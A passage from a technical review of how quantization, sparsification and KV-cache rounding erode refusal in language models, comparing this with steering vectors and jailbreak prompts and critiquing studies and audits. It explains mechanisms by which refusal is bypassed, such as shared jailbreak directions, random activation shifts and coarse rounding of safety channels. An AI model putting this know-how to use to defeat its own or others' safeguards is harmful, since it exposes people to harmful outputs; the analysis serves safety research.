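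In Llama-3.1, the uncorrected vectors weakened refusal of some kinds of jailbreak prompt whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them. At a strength of 1.5, adding the vectors raised the success rate of one kind by 30 percentage points, and subtracting them raised it by 24, averaged over the three traits. If refusal depended on one threshold along one line, reversing a vector that pushed a prompt toward compliance would push the prompt toward refusal. Moving the activation too far in either direction seems to have disrupted refusal. The slope that Li and colleagues used can't detect this kind of damage, because it subtracts the result for one sign from the result for the other.

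Random vectors have no preferred sign, so any consistent damage they cause is probably of this kind. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that steering in random directions can compromise safety.

### What jailbreak prompts have in common

A jailbreak prompt changes only the text, and the model's arithmetic stays exact. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how this change in text shifts the activations. They ran each harmful request with and without the jailbreak wording, took the difference between the activations at the end of the instruction, and averaged it over many requests to get one vector for each type of jailbreak. They did this for about a dozen effective types in each of four models that are easy to jailbreak.

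The jailbreak types differ greatly in wording, and one uses nonsense strings of characters. Yet their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 within each model. The vector for translating the request into Italian, a method that rarely got an answer, was less similar to them, and a vector for happiness was less similar still. Most of the effective types add many instructions to the request, and their vectors may partly reflect those added instructions, so a comparison with failed jailbreaks of similar length and style would be stronger.

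The steering results are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type while the model processed successful prompts of all types. The success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector, and usually below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to between 57% and 71%, and some of the replies that no longer counted as successes were off topic.

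In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from a harmfulness direction, which Ball and colleagues computed from harmful requests and harmless rewrites with similar wording. To see how much this mattered, they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. In Vicuna-13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still worked, up from 2% with the full vectors. In Qwen1.5-14B, the figure rose from almost zero to 30%, while in MPT-7B it hardly changed. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of the shared mechanism in most models, but subtracting the vectors without that component still blocked more jailbreaks than subtracting random ones.

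The size of the reduction in harmfulness didn't predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. In Vicuna-13B, one of the two jailbreak types that generally reduced harmfulness most got harmful answers to only 33% of requests. In Qwen1.5-14B, a type that reduced it much less worked on 96% of requests. Ball and colleagues also measured the reduction only on successful jailbreaks, so we can't tell whether failed attempts reduced it as much. A lower score may even be accurate for a prompt that is mostly about something harmless.

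### Leaving the harmful region

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025), Gao, Geng and colleagues describe jailbreaks much as Zhang and colleagues describe approximation error. According to a figure caption, jailbreak prompts "shift harmful activations into the benign space to evade safety checks". The figure shows MDS plots of Vicuna-7B's last-token activations for 32,507 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts.

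According to the text of the paper, however, the jailbreak prompts leave the harmful region but form regions of their own, with little overlap. Gao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found jailbreaks among the benign prompts because they used too few prompts. With 100 prompts of each type, a plot of the first layer showed harmful and benign prompts on opposite sides of a straight line, with most jailbreaks on the benign side. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two, and half the jailbreaks fell with the harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues' plot of approximated activations also comes from a first layer, so it may be just as sensitive to the choice of prompts.

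Gao and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a closed boundary around the harmful prompts. A prompt that leaves the enclosed region in any direction may get an answer, even if it ends up nowhere near the benign prompts. To test this, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions:

a′ = a + r·û

Here û is a random direction of length 1 and r is the distance. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. As r grew, this rate fell at all four plotted layers, and at the first layer it fell sharply between distances of 10 and 20. Gao and colleagues use the distance where the rate falls most steeply as an estimate of where the boundary lies.

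In Vicuna-7B's 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of length 20 typically moves a prompt only about 0.3 along any one line, including the line from the harmful group to the benign one. A direct move toward the benign prompts therefore can't easily explain the lost refusals, although later layers could turn the shift into such a move. The test supports a closed boundary only if the shifted model still answers the requests coherently, because broken text that merely lacks a refusal would be weak evidence about a boundary.

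The steepest fall came at larger distances in deeper layers, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the safe region expands with depth. But activation vectors also generally get longer with depth, so this result could occur even if the region stayed the same size relative to the activations.

Having activations in the harmful region also doesn't guarantee that a prompt will be refused. Gao and colleagues built a defence that pulls extreme activation entries back toward their usual range. They report that it brought all the jailbreak activations into the harmful region, up from less than 40%. With the defence on, Vicuna-7B resisted every prompt from one attack, but only 44% from another and 58% from a third. If these measurements cover comparable prompts, many jailbreaks succeeded even though their activations were in the harmful region.

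### How numerical error differs

| | Steering vector | Jailbreak prompt | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone changes | activations at chosen layers | the text | the arithmetic, wherever the model uses the approximation |
| How the shift varies | same direction for every prompt | varies with the prompt, but shares a direction within and across types | varies with the activation and the number format |
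| What determines its direction | examples of a desired behaviour | wording chosen because it gets an answer | the rule for rounding, zeroing or fitting a curve |

The contrast between steering and approximation is less sharp than the table suggests, because an approximation error can contain a constant part. Let e(x) be the error for an activation x, and let ē be its average over many prompts. Then

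e(x) = ē + (e(x) − ē)

The average error ē is the same for every prompt, so it acts like an unintended steering vector. The rest of the error varies by prompt and acts more like noise.

The size of the constant part depends on the type of approximation. If rounding changes a weight matrix from W to W + E, the error for an activation x is Ex, and the average error is E times the average activation. Fomin found that activations from quite different prompts tend to be similar, so they share a large component, which E turns into the same error every time. Rounding the activations themselves at a fine spacing should give a much smaller constant part, because the error in an entry changes sign as the entry varies by a fraction of a step. At a coarse spacing, many entries round to zero whatever the prompt. If such an entry is usually positive, its error is usually negative, so the constant part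 grows again, as it does with sparsification.

Li and colleagues' findings should apply to this constant part. Researchers could average the difference between exact and approximated activations over ordinary prompts and measure how far that average points away from the refusal direction. They could then subtract it while the approximated model runs and see whether refusals return. Li and Kasneci's results suggest that low overlap with the refusal direction wouldn't rule out damage, since removing the known refusal direction repaired so little.

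The sizes of the steering effects don't carry over to numerical error, because developers make a steering vector strong enough to visibly change the model's behaviour, while operators choose an approximation that they hope will change nothing. The jailbreak results carry over least. People keep the jailbreak prompts that work, and the added text contains instructions that the model can follow. Rounding error isn't selected for weakening refusal and contains no instructions, so the fact that successful jailbreaks share a direction doesn't imply that approximation errors share it.

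Random shifts are the closest match to the varying part of the error, and their effect depended on whether the model initially refused or answered the prompts. They removed refusals when Gao and colleagues started with harmful requests that the model refused. Ball and colleagues started with jailbreaks that the model answered, and random vectors stopped 29 to 43% of them in the four easily jailbroken models. Noise from approximation should likewise turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, so its net effect depends on the mix of prompts. Llama-3.1 refused nearly every AdvBench request before Zhang and colleagues added any error, so AdvBench can measure only the loss of refusals in a model like this.

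## Why a small error can matter: directions, channels and margins

An error with no preferred direction barely moves an activation along any particular line. Suppose the error has length e in a space of d dimensions, and we measure it along d axes at right angles to one another. The squares of the d components add up to e². If the error favours no axis, each square averages e²/d, so the typical component along any one axis, including the refusal direction, is

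e/√d

In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so an error 10% as long as the activation typically moves it toward or away from refusal by 0.16% of the activation's length. If all 32 layers added independent errors of that size and no layer amplified them, the total shift would typically grow by a factor of √32, to about 0.9%.

Such small movements don't easily explain how a model could come to answer half the harmful requests it used to refuse. The calculation leaves out four main possible explanations. The refusal signal may be so weak that a tiny error obscures it. The error may do most of its damage in the few channels (positions in the vector) that refusal depends on. Many prompts may lie so close to the point where the model stops refusing that a tiny change is enough to move them past it. Later layers may also amplify the error.

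### A signal too weak to survive

Xu and colleagues offer the weak-signal explanation in their study of the KV cache. They compare the strength of the signal in the r dimensions that carry refusal with the average strength across all d dimensions:

α = (|h_S|² / r) / (|h|² / d)

Here h is the activation and h_S is its part in the refusal dimensions. If the noise is equally strong in every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio in the refusal dimensions is α times that of the whole activation. They argue that perplexity draws on the whole activation, so an α of 0.01 would leave refusal 100 times more exposed to noise than perplexity.

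With a single refusal direction in 4,096 dimensions, an α of 0.01 means that the refusal component is 0.16% of the activation's length. A 10% error typically has a component of the same size along that direction.

The abstract presents this as the root cause, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure α. They note that a value between 0.001 and 0.01 would fit the gap they saw between lost refusals and perplexity. Such low values are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' plot, where harmful and benign prompts visibly separate, because a difference of 0.16% of the activation's length would normally be too small to see among the other differences between prompts. The ratio also measures the size of the refusal component, but vulnerability to error depends on how far that component is from the threshold. A harmless prompt with no refusal component would have an α of zero and so count as infinitely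 vulnerable, even if the model is nowhere near refusing it.

### When one channel sets the scale for the rest

Their other explanation starts from outlier channels, whose values vary far more than those of other channels. If the program rounds all the channels of a key vector to 4 bits with one shared scale, and the widest channel has a range of 40, the 16 possible values divide that range into 15 steps of about 2.67 each.

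Now suppose that a second channel helps the model decide whether to refuse, and that its values run from −1 to 1. The nearest nonzero values that can be recovered are −2.67 and 2.67, so everything in the second channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the channel would have a step of 2/15 = 0.13 and could still take sixteen different values after rounding. The e/√d calculation doesn't show this loss because it compares the error with the whole activation, while the error in this channel is as large as the values themselves.

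The mean squared error from rounding is about one-twelfth of the squared step. Xu and colleagues use this to calculate how much of the error in the safety channels disappears when each channel gets its own scale:

reduction = 1 − (average of R_c² over the safety channels) / R²

R_c is the range of channel c, and R is the largest range of any channel. In the example, the reduction is 1 − 2²/40², or 99.75%. If the safety channel had a range of 38, it would already use most of the grid, and its own scale would remove less than 10% of the error. Finer scales should therefore rescue refusal when it depends on small channels and do little when it depends on the outliers. (The one-twelfth rule assumes that a channel's values spread over many steps, which isn't true of a channel that rounds to zero. But correcting for this in the example still gives a reduction above 99%.)

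To test this, they found the layer in each model that caused the most refusal flips when they rounded only that layer to 3 bits. They then compared using one scale for the whole layer with using a separate scale for each channel. Separate scales cut the flip rate from 33.3% to 4.2% in DeepSeek-7B, and from 68.8% to 31.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

They also rounded only some of the channels in that layer. In DeepSeek-7B, rounding the largest 5% of channels flipped no refusals, and rounding the other 95% flipped 2.1%. Rounding either group alone did little damage, so the damage from rounding them together seems to come from the scale they share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the largest 5% flipped 31.2% of refusals, compared with 6.2% for a random 5%, so refusal in this model apparently depends partly on the outlier channels themselves.

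Some of the scores are based on very few prompts. Gemma-2-9B has a reduction of 100%, but the shared scale had flipped only three of its refusals (5.4%). No model scored below 50%, so none is a clear example of the case where refusal lies wholly in the outliers and finer scales don't help.

### Eleven models with rounded caches

For the main results, Xu and colleagues rounded the cached keys and values with one scale per token. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200 replies. The table shows what 4-bit rounding did:

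| Model | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits | AdvBench requests refused, 16 → 4 bits | AdvBench refusals flipped | HarmBench refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 20.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70 → 4.08 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% | 15.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.30 → 5.45 | 91.9% → 88.5% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
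| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54 → 6.60 | 96.9% → 93.5% | 4.8% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.86 → 7.50 | 93.8% → 91.9% | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.59 → 4.73 | 94.8% → 93.8% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.43 → 7.18 | 93.1% → 94.4% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73 → 7.85 | 99.0% → 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.71 → 4.09 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.02 → 10.25 | 98.1% → 98.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

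Rounding changed which requests Mistral-7B refused but barely changed the total, although the model is their main example of lost refusals that don't show up in perplexity. It refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench requests at 16 bits and 322 at 4 bits. Fifty refusals became answers, so 44 answers must have become refusals. At 3 bits, it refused 330, even though 17.1% of the original refusals had flipped. Rounding also changed which requests Mixtral refused, but its total at 4 bits was the same as at full precision.

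Qwen-2.5-7B did stop refusing, but its perplexity was almost 45,000, which means it could no longer predict ordinary text. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as length limits, fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. Even an 8-bit cache lowered the score to 59.9% while flipping only 0.2% of AdvBench refusals, so in this model instruction following weakened before refusal did.

The result closest to everyday use comes from vLLM, a program many operators use to run models. Xu and colleagues used it to run Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench requests with the cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Of 99 refusals, 7 flipped with one version of FP8 and 30 with a coarser version that an operator could choose as an ordinary 8-bit setting.

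A shared scale doesn't easily explain the FP8 result. An FP8 number uses some of its bits for an exponent, as in scientific notation, so the gaps between representable values are small for small numbers and large for large ones. In the coarser version of FP8, the only values between 1 and 2 are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Channels with small values keep the same relative precision however large the outliers are, and the largest errors fall on the outliers. This fits the other evidence that Qwen's refusals depend partly on its outlier channels.

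### Refusals close to the threshold

The flips in both directions in Mistral-7B look like the work of small errors on prompts that could have gone either way. Xu and colleagues describe this with a refusal margin, m = w · h − θ, where w is the direction the model uses, h is the activation and θ is the threshold. The model refuses when m is positive. If the error adds random noise to the margin, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

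P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A prompt right at the threshold has a 50% chance of flipping. At a margin of one σ the chance is 16%, at two it is 2.3%, and at three it is 0.1%. An error can therefore be tiny compared with the activation and still flip the prompts that are near the threshold.

The table contains good evidence for this, although Xu and colleagues don't use it this way. In ten of the eleven models, the same rounding flipped a larger share of refusals on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, lost 9.9% of its refusals on HarmBench and 1.8% on AdvBench. The exception, Qwen-2.5-7B, lost almost all of its refusals on both. Each model used the same number format in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Even before rounding, all eleven models refused HarmBench requests less often, which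 suggests that more of those requests lie near the threshold.

Studies of other decisions find the same pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score replies to choose between them. It measures each margin in units of the noise that quantization adds. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of the changed choices had margins below two units. Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall scores stayed the same, much as happened with Mistral's refusals.

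An answer can flip even when its margin is wide. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that a decision model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and that these questions accounted for 86 to 90% of the flips in two 4-bit builds. But one of those builds also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers (about 0.06%) in which the original was at least 90% confident, so a confident refusal at full precision doesn't guarantee a refusal at 4 bits.

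It is possible to estimate the number of flips without following each prompt. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small, independent noise on the scores from which a model picks its next token:

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each token's score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of decisions per unit of margin near a tie. If 5% of decisions fall within each unit of margin near zero, noise of 0.2 would flip about 0.56% of them, and doubling the noise would double the flips. Decisions with large margins don't enter the formula, so a model with a large average margin can still flip often if many of its decisions are near-ties.

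The same study compares real compression methods with undirected noise that changes the model's predictions by the same overall amount. The noise caused a median of 14% more flips, so for ordinary next-token choices, compression errors are no more damaging than random errors that change predictions by the same amount. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports consistent results for models that fill in many positions of a text at once, with weights and activations both at 4 bits. When the top two choices were almost tied, quantization changed the choice 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected by chance. But these results average over all kinds of tokens, mostly in harmless text. Errors could favour compliance on harmful prompts and still look random in such an average.

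*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the idea of thin margins to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. A small error usually promotes the option that was already the runner-up. Quantized agents should therefore make mistakes that the originals sometimes made anyway, and only 0.18% of their failures were new. Refusal can be tested in the same way. If thin margins cause the flips, the requests that a quantized model stops refusing should be those that the original occasionally answers when researchers sample many replies. *Technical Report 146*, an unreviewed project report, finds almost no correlation (0.08) between the loss of safety and changes in first-token uncertainty, but it compares whole quantized models, so it can't show whether the uncertain prompts within each model were the ones that flipped.

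### Shrinking margins

The noise considered so far has a mean of zero, but quantization may also shrink margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues propose that margins shrink roughly linearly. If every margin shrank to 70% of its original size, the shrinkage alone would change no decision, because positive margins would stay positive, but the same noise would flip more decisions. A margin of 2σ would become 1.4σ, and the chance of a flip would rise from 2.3% to 8.1%. If the linear rule also subtracted a constant, prompts with very small margins would flip even without noise.

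*HiFA4* (2026) offers some direct evidence of shrinkage. It compares 16-bit attention with two versions of 4-bit attention on questions that all three answered correctly. Simple 4-bit rounding noticeably narrowed the gap between the top two scores, and suppressing outliers in the keys and applying another correction widened it again. Noise alone could cause some of this narrowing when there are several wrong options, because it is likely to raise the score of at least one. The result still connects outlier channels with thin margins, since one large channel can make rounding coarser and leave the model closer to changing its answer.

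### Why more than half of the refusals can disappear

Random noise with a mean of zero has a 50% chance of flipping a refusal at the threshold and a smaller chance of flipping one with a positive margin, so on average it can't flip more than half of refusals. Xu and colleagues use their margin formula to explain why Gemma-2-9B's flip rate rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits, but the formula can't give a rate above 50%.

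Zhang and colleagues' results also cross that line. Llama-3.1 under TEAL and Llama-2-7B under random noise each answered 57% of the AdvBench requests while still predicting text well. A single threshold with undirected error on the margin can't explain these results. The error may push many prompts the same way, away from refusal, which would support Zhang and colleagues' account. Or the boundary may be closed, as Gao and colleagues proposed, so that a prompt can leave the enclosed region in any direction. A reply also involves several decisions in a row, and noise that changes from token to token could turn a refusal into an answer at any of them.

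At 2 bits, the models may refuse less simply because they are broken. All eleven lost between 50% and 98% of their AdvBench refusals, and their perplexities rose to between about 100 and 94,000. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) argues that quantization can fail either because errors build up while the model's computation keeps its normal pattern or because the computation itself collapses.

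Xu and colleagues also tested the 2-bit models on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe prompts, up from 2.0%, but answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. They conclude that the models lost the ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A push away from refusal would have reduced refusals of safe prompts, not increased them.

But a model that couldn't tell safe prompts from unsafe ones would refuse both at about the same rate. Yi-1.5-9B refused at most 58% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 85.2% of the safe ones. The same calculation gives a lower refusal rate for unsafe prompts in all eleven models. Rounding is unlikely to have made every model more willing to answer unsafe prompts than safe ones. More likely, WildGuard tended to label broken replies as refusals when the prompt was safe and as answers when the prompt was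 unsafe. The 2-bit flip rates would then be a poor measure of how much harmful help the models gave.

Qwen-2.5-7B shows the same reversal at 4 bits, where it refused 97.2% of safe XSTest prompts and only 10% of AdvBench requests. This casts doubt on its 90.3% flip rate. Human labelers found a similar rate, 90.5%, under rules that counted garbled text as refusal. But they checked only 200 replies from four models, and a model with a perplexity of 45,000 seems unlikely to write usable instructions.

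### Which layers matter

If later layers amplify errors, rounding the first layers should do the most damage. Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others exact. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, the fourth layer was the most sensitive, at 34.2%. These two models fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most, but in other models the most sensitive layer came later. It was the 13th of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini, the 15th of 40 in Mistral-Small-24B and the 32nd of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

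Rounding several layers together also gives mixed results:

| Layers rounded to 3 bits | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 81.6% | 34.8% |
| Last 17 | 26.3% | 76.1% |
| All 32 | 60.5% | 91.3% |

Mistral is much more sensitive to errors in its early layers, and Phi can lose most of its refusals from errors in the second half of its layers. In Mistral, rounding every layer flipped fewer refusals than rounding only the first four, so the effects of rounding each layer don't simply add up. Each percentage is based on fewer than 50 refusals, but the differences between the models are too large to attribute to chance.

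None of this measures amplification directly. A layer can be sensitive because later layers enlarge its errors, or because its outliers cause larger rounding errors. To separate the two, researchers would have to scale the errors to the activations at each depth. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes the difference between concentrated and distributed refusal to how developers trained the model after pretraining, not to its architecture.

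### Protecting layers and using finer scales

Xu and colleagues used their layer and channel tests to choose a repair for each of nine models. One repair keeps the most important layers of the cache at 16 bits. The other gives each group of 64 channels its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Neither requires retraining. The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals that flipped:

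| Model | Cache precision | Repair | Before | After | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | group scales | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | group scales | 10.2% | 4.2% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 bits | group scales | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | group scales | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3% |
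| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | group scales | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | group scales | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | group scales | 46.2% | 2.5% | 3% |

Gemma-2-9B gives the best evidence for the channel explanation. At the same bits per number, its refusals came back when outliers stopped setting the scale for every other channel. They also came back completely when Xu and colleagues mixed the channels together before rounding, which spreads the outliers out. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 2 bits, however, mixing raised the flip rate from 80.2% to 92.4%. Xu and colleagues expected this, because mixing should hurt a model whose refusals depend on the outliers.

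These repairs may restore the whole model rather than refusal in particular, because Gemma's perplexity at 2 bits was 2,589 before the repair. Mistral-7B gives a more informative comparison because it still wrote normally, and group scales prevented only about half of its flips.

The diagnosis is also less reliable than the repairs. KIVI, a published method that uses separate scales for the key channels, cut the flip rate at 2 bits by 97% in Mistral-Small-24B but by only 22% in DeepSeek-7B, even though DeepSeek scored higher on the channel test. The written rules call for both repairs in models with high scores and many sensitive layers, such as Mistral-7B and Mixtral, but Xu and colleagues prescribed only group scales for them. Their claim to have predicted the right repair for every model therefore depends partly on how they applied the rules.

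LLaMA-3.1-8B fits this pattern worst. It scored 70% on the channel test, so finer scales should help, but in a harsher diagnostic test, group scales raised its flip rate by almost half, to 68.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its refusals depending on many layers. However, rounding one layer at a time flipped more than 10% of refusals for only 3 of its 32 layers, compared with 12 in Mistral-7B and 33 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

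With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, to 31, but only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals flipped. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, TEAL removed more than half of the same model's refusals with little change in perplexity. The two studies used different templates and classifiers, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Evidently, an approximation that raises perplexity less can remove more refusals, so testing a model with a rounded cache doesn't show that it will still refuse with approximated activations.

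## Comparing quantized models with their originals

Most compressed models that people download have rounded weights, so researchers have tested rounded weights far more often than rounded activations. They give the same harmful requests to the original model and the copy, then compare how often each refuses. Their results range from almost no change to a fall of 68 percentage points in the refusal rate, and some copies refuse more than their originals.

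### Audits with conflicting results

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four rounding methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. AWQ and QUIK round each weight separately, while QuIP# and AQLM replace several weights at once with entries from a shared table. For the test, they took questions from an existing set, kept those that GPT-4o expected a model to refuse, and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model labelled safe:

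| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits didn't reliably predict safety either, since Llama did about as well with 2-bit AQLM as with 4-bit AWQ. Five linguists also labelled replies from some of the Llama copies. With 2-bit QuIP#, unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and garbled or repetitive ones rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, which accounted for about half of the drop in safe replies.

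A multiple-choice audit may miss lost refusals entirely. In the same study, Llama and a copy with its refusal direction removed both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, but only 63.3% of the copy's replies to the 1,067 open questions were safe. A model can evidently choose the safe answer from a list and still give an unsafe reply to an open question.

Kaya credits Kharinaev and colleagues with an audit of 66 quantized variants. The February 2025 version of their paper reports 24 evaluation settings on two models, and its table of open-ended results covers ten quantized copies. The figure of 66 probably comes from a later revision.

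Kadadekar's audit, the source of the 68-point fall, covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It includes GGUF copies, made for the program llama.cpp, along with 4-bit copies made with AWQ and GPTQ. According to a judge model, none of the copies in the common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. The largest changes were 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. (The 68 points come from a separate, direct count of refusals.)

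The worst losses were in Llama-3.2-1B, but they may not be due to rounding alone. Both 4-bit copies scored about 8 points higher than the original on BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. Rounding normally makes a model slightly worse, so the copies and the original may also have differed in something else, such as the software or the prompt format.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine chat models from six families and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. 4-bit AWQ lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. It most clearly damaged SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest refusal and went from answering 18.5% of harmful requests to 36.0%.

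Different measures could explain part of the conflict. A quantized copy that rambles instead of refusing has a lower refusal rate, but its attack success rate doesn't necessarily rise. The choice of models probably matters more. Large losses appeared mostly in small models or in models that already refused unreliably, which presumably have more prompts near the point where refusal fails.

Prasad and Pal also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At the highest setting, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in one case, though average attack success often changed only modestly. Comparing single replies can therefore make ordinary randomness look like an effect of quantization. Quantization and temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

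Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) report in *Jagged Robustness* that safeguards degrade unevenly. On 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a simpler 4-bit method called INT4. The INT4 model fulfilled 13 more requests than the 16-bit model, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a second comparison, which used 426 requests and a different judge, the rate rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is stronger evidence of an increase. The original model's rate was 14.7% in the first comparison and 35.9% in the second, so the absolute rate depends heavily on the test.

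The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fulfilment rate rose far more at INT4, from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the judge probably counted some broken replies as fulfilled requests. The share of incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. With AWQ, the same model stayed mostly coherent and its fulfilment rate rose by only 3.6 points.

### What happens to the refusal direction

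If quantization weakened refusal by damaging the refusal direction, a quantized model's direction should differ from the original's. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They identified each compressed copy's refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, which picks the most effective layer and template token. Removing this direction still made the copies answer harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones.

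They then measured how similar each copy's direction was to the original's. They tested two quantization methods and pruning, which sets weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also uses sample prompts to judge which weights matter.

| Compression | Cosine similarity, Llama-2-7B | Cosine similarity, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), 8 bits | 0.996 | 0.990 |
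| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, ordinary sample prompts | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, harmful sample prompts | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | not reported |

Quantization barely changed the direction. (The 50% compression rate given for every method would mean 8 bits for AWQ instead of the usual 4.) Chhabra and Khalili argue that the small change in direction explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones, but their own figures make that doubtful.

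In four of the five pruned copies, the best direction came from a different layer or token than in the original. In Llama-2, for example, it moved from the last template token to the fifth from last. The low similarities are therefore between vectors from different places in the model, which might differ just as much without pruning. In the fifth copy, Llama-3 with ordinary sample prompts, the layer and token stayed the same and the similarity was 0.902.

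Similarity also didn't predict lost refusals. Magnitude pruning and Wanda with harmful sample prompts altered Llama-2's direction by almost the same amount, with similarities of 0.337 and 0.351. Yet the model answered 60% of plain AdvBench requests after magnitude pruning and 17% after Wanda, compared with 16% before pruning. Chhabra and Khalili tested refusal on only 100 of these requests, and their main comparison of attack success rates leaves out the quantized copies.

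Kadadekar found that a quantized model can lose most of its refusals while its refusal direction stays almost the same. The similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantized copy tested, and it was no lower in the copies that lost most of their refusals than in the others.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the direction is a difference between two averages. Suppose that rounding adds the same error ē to every activation, and let μ stand for a group's average. Then the new direction is

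(μ_harmful + ē) − (μ_harmless + ē) = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The shared shift ē doesn't change the direction, even if it pushes every harmful prompt past the point where the model stops refusing. Independent random errors mostly cancel in the averages, so they change the direction little. A stable direction is therefore compatible with either kind of error, and it isn't evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim that harmful activations move into benign regions.

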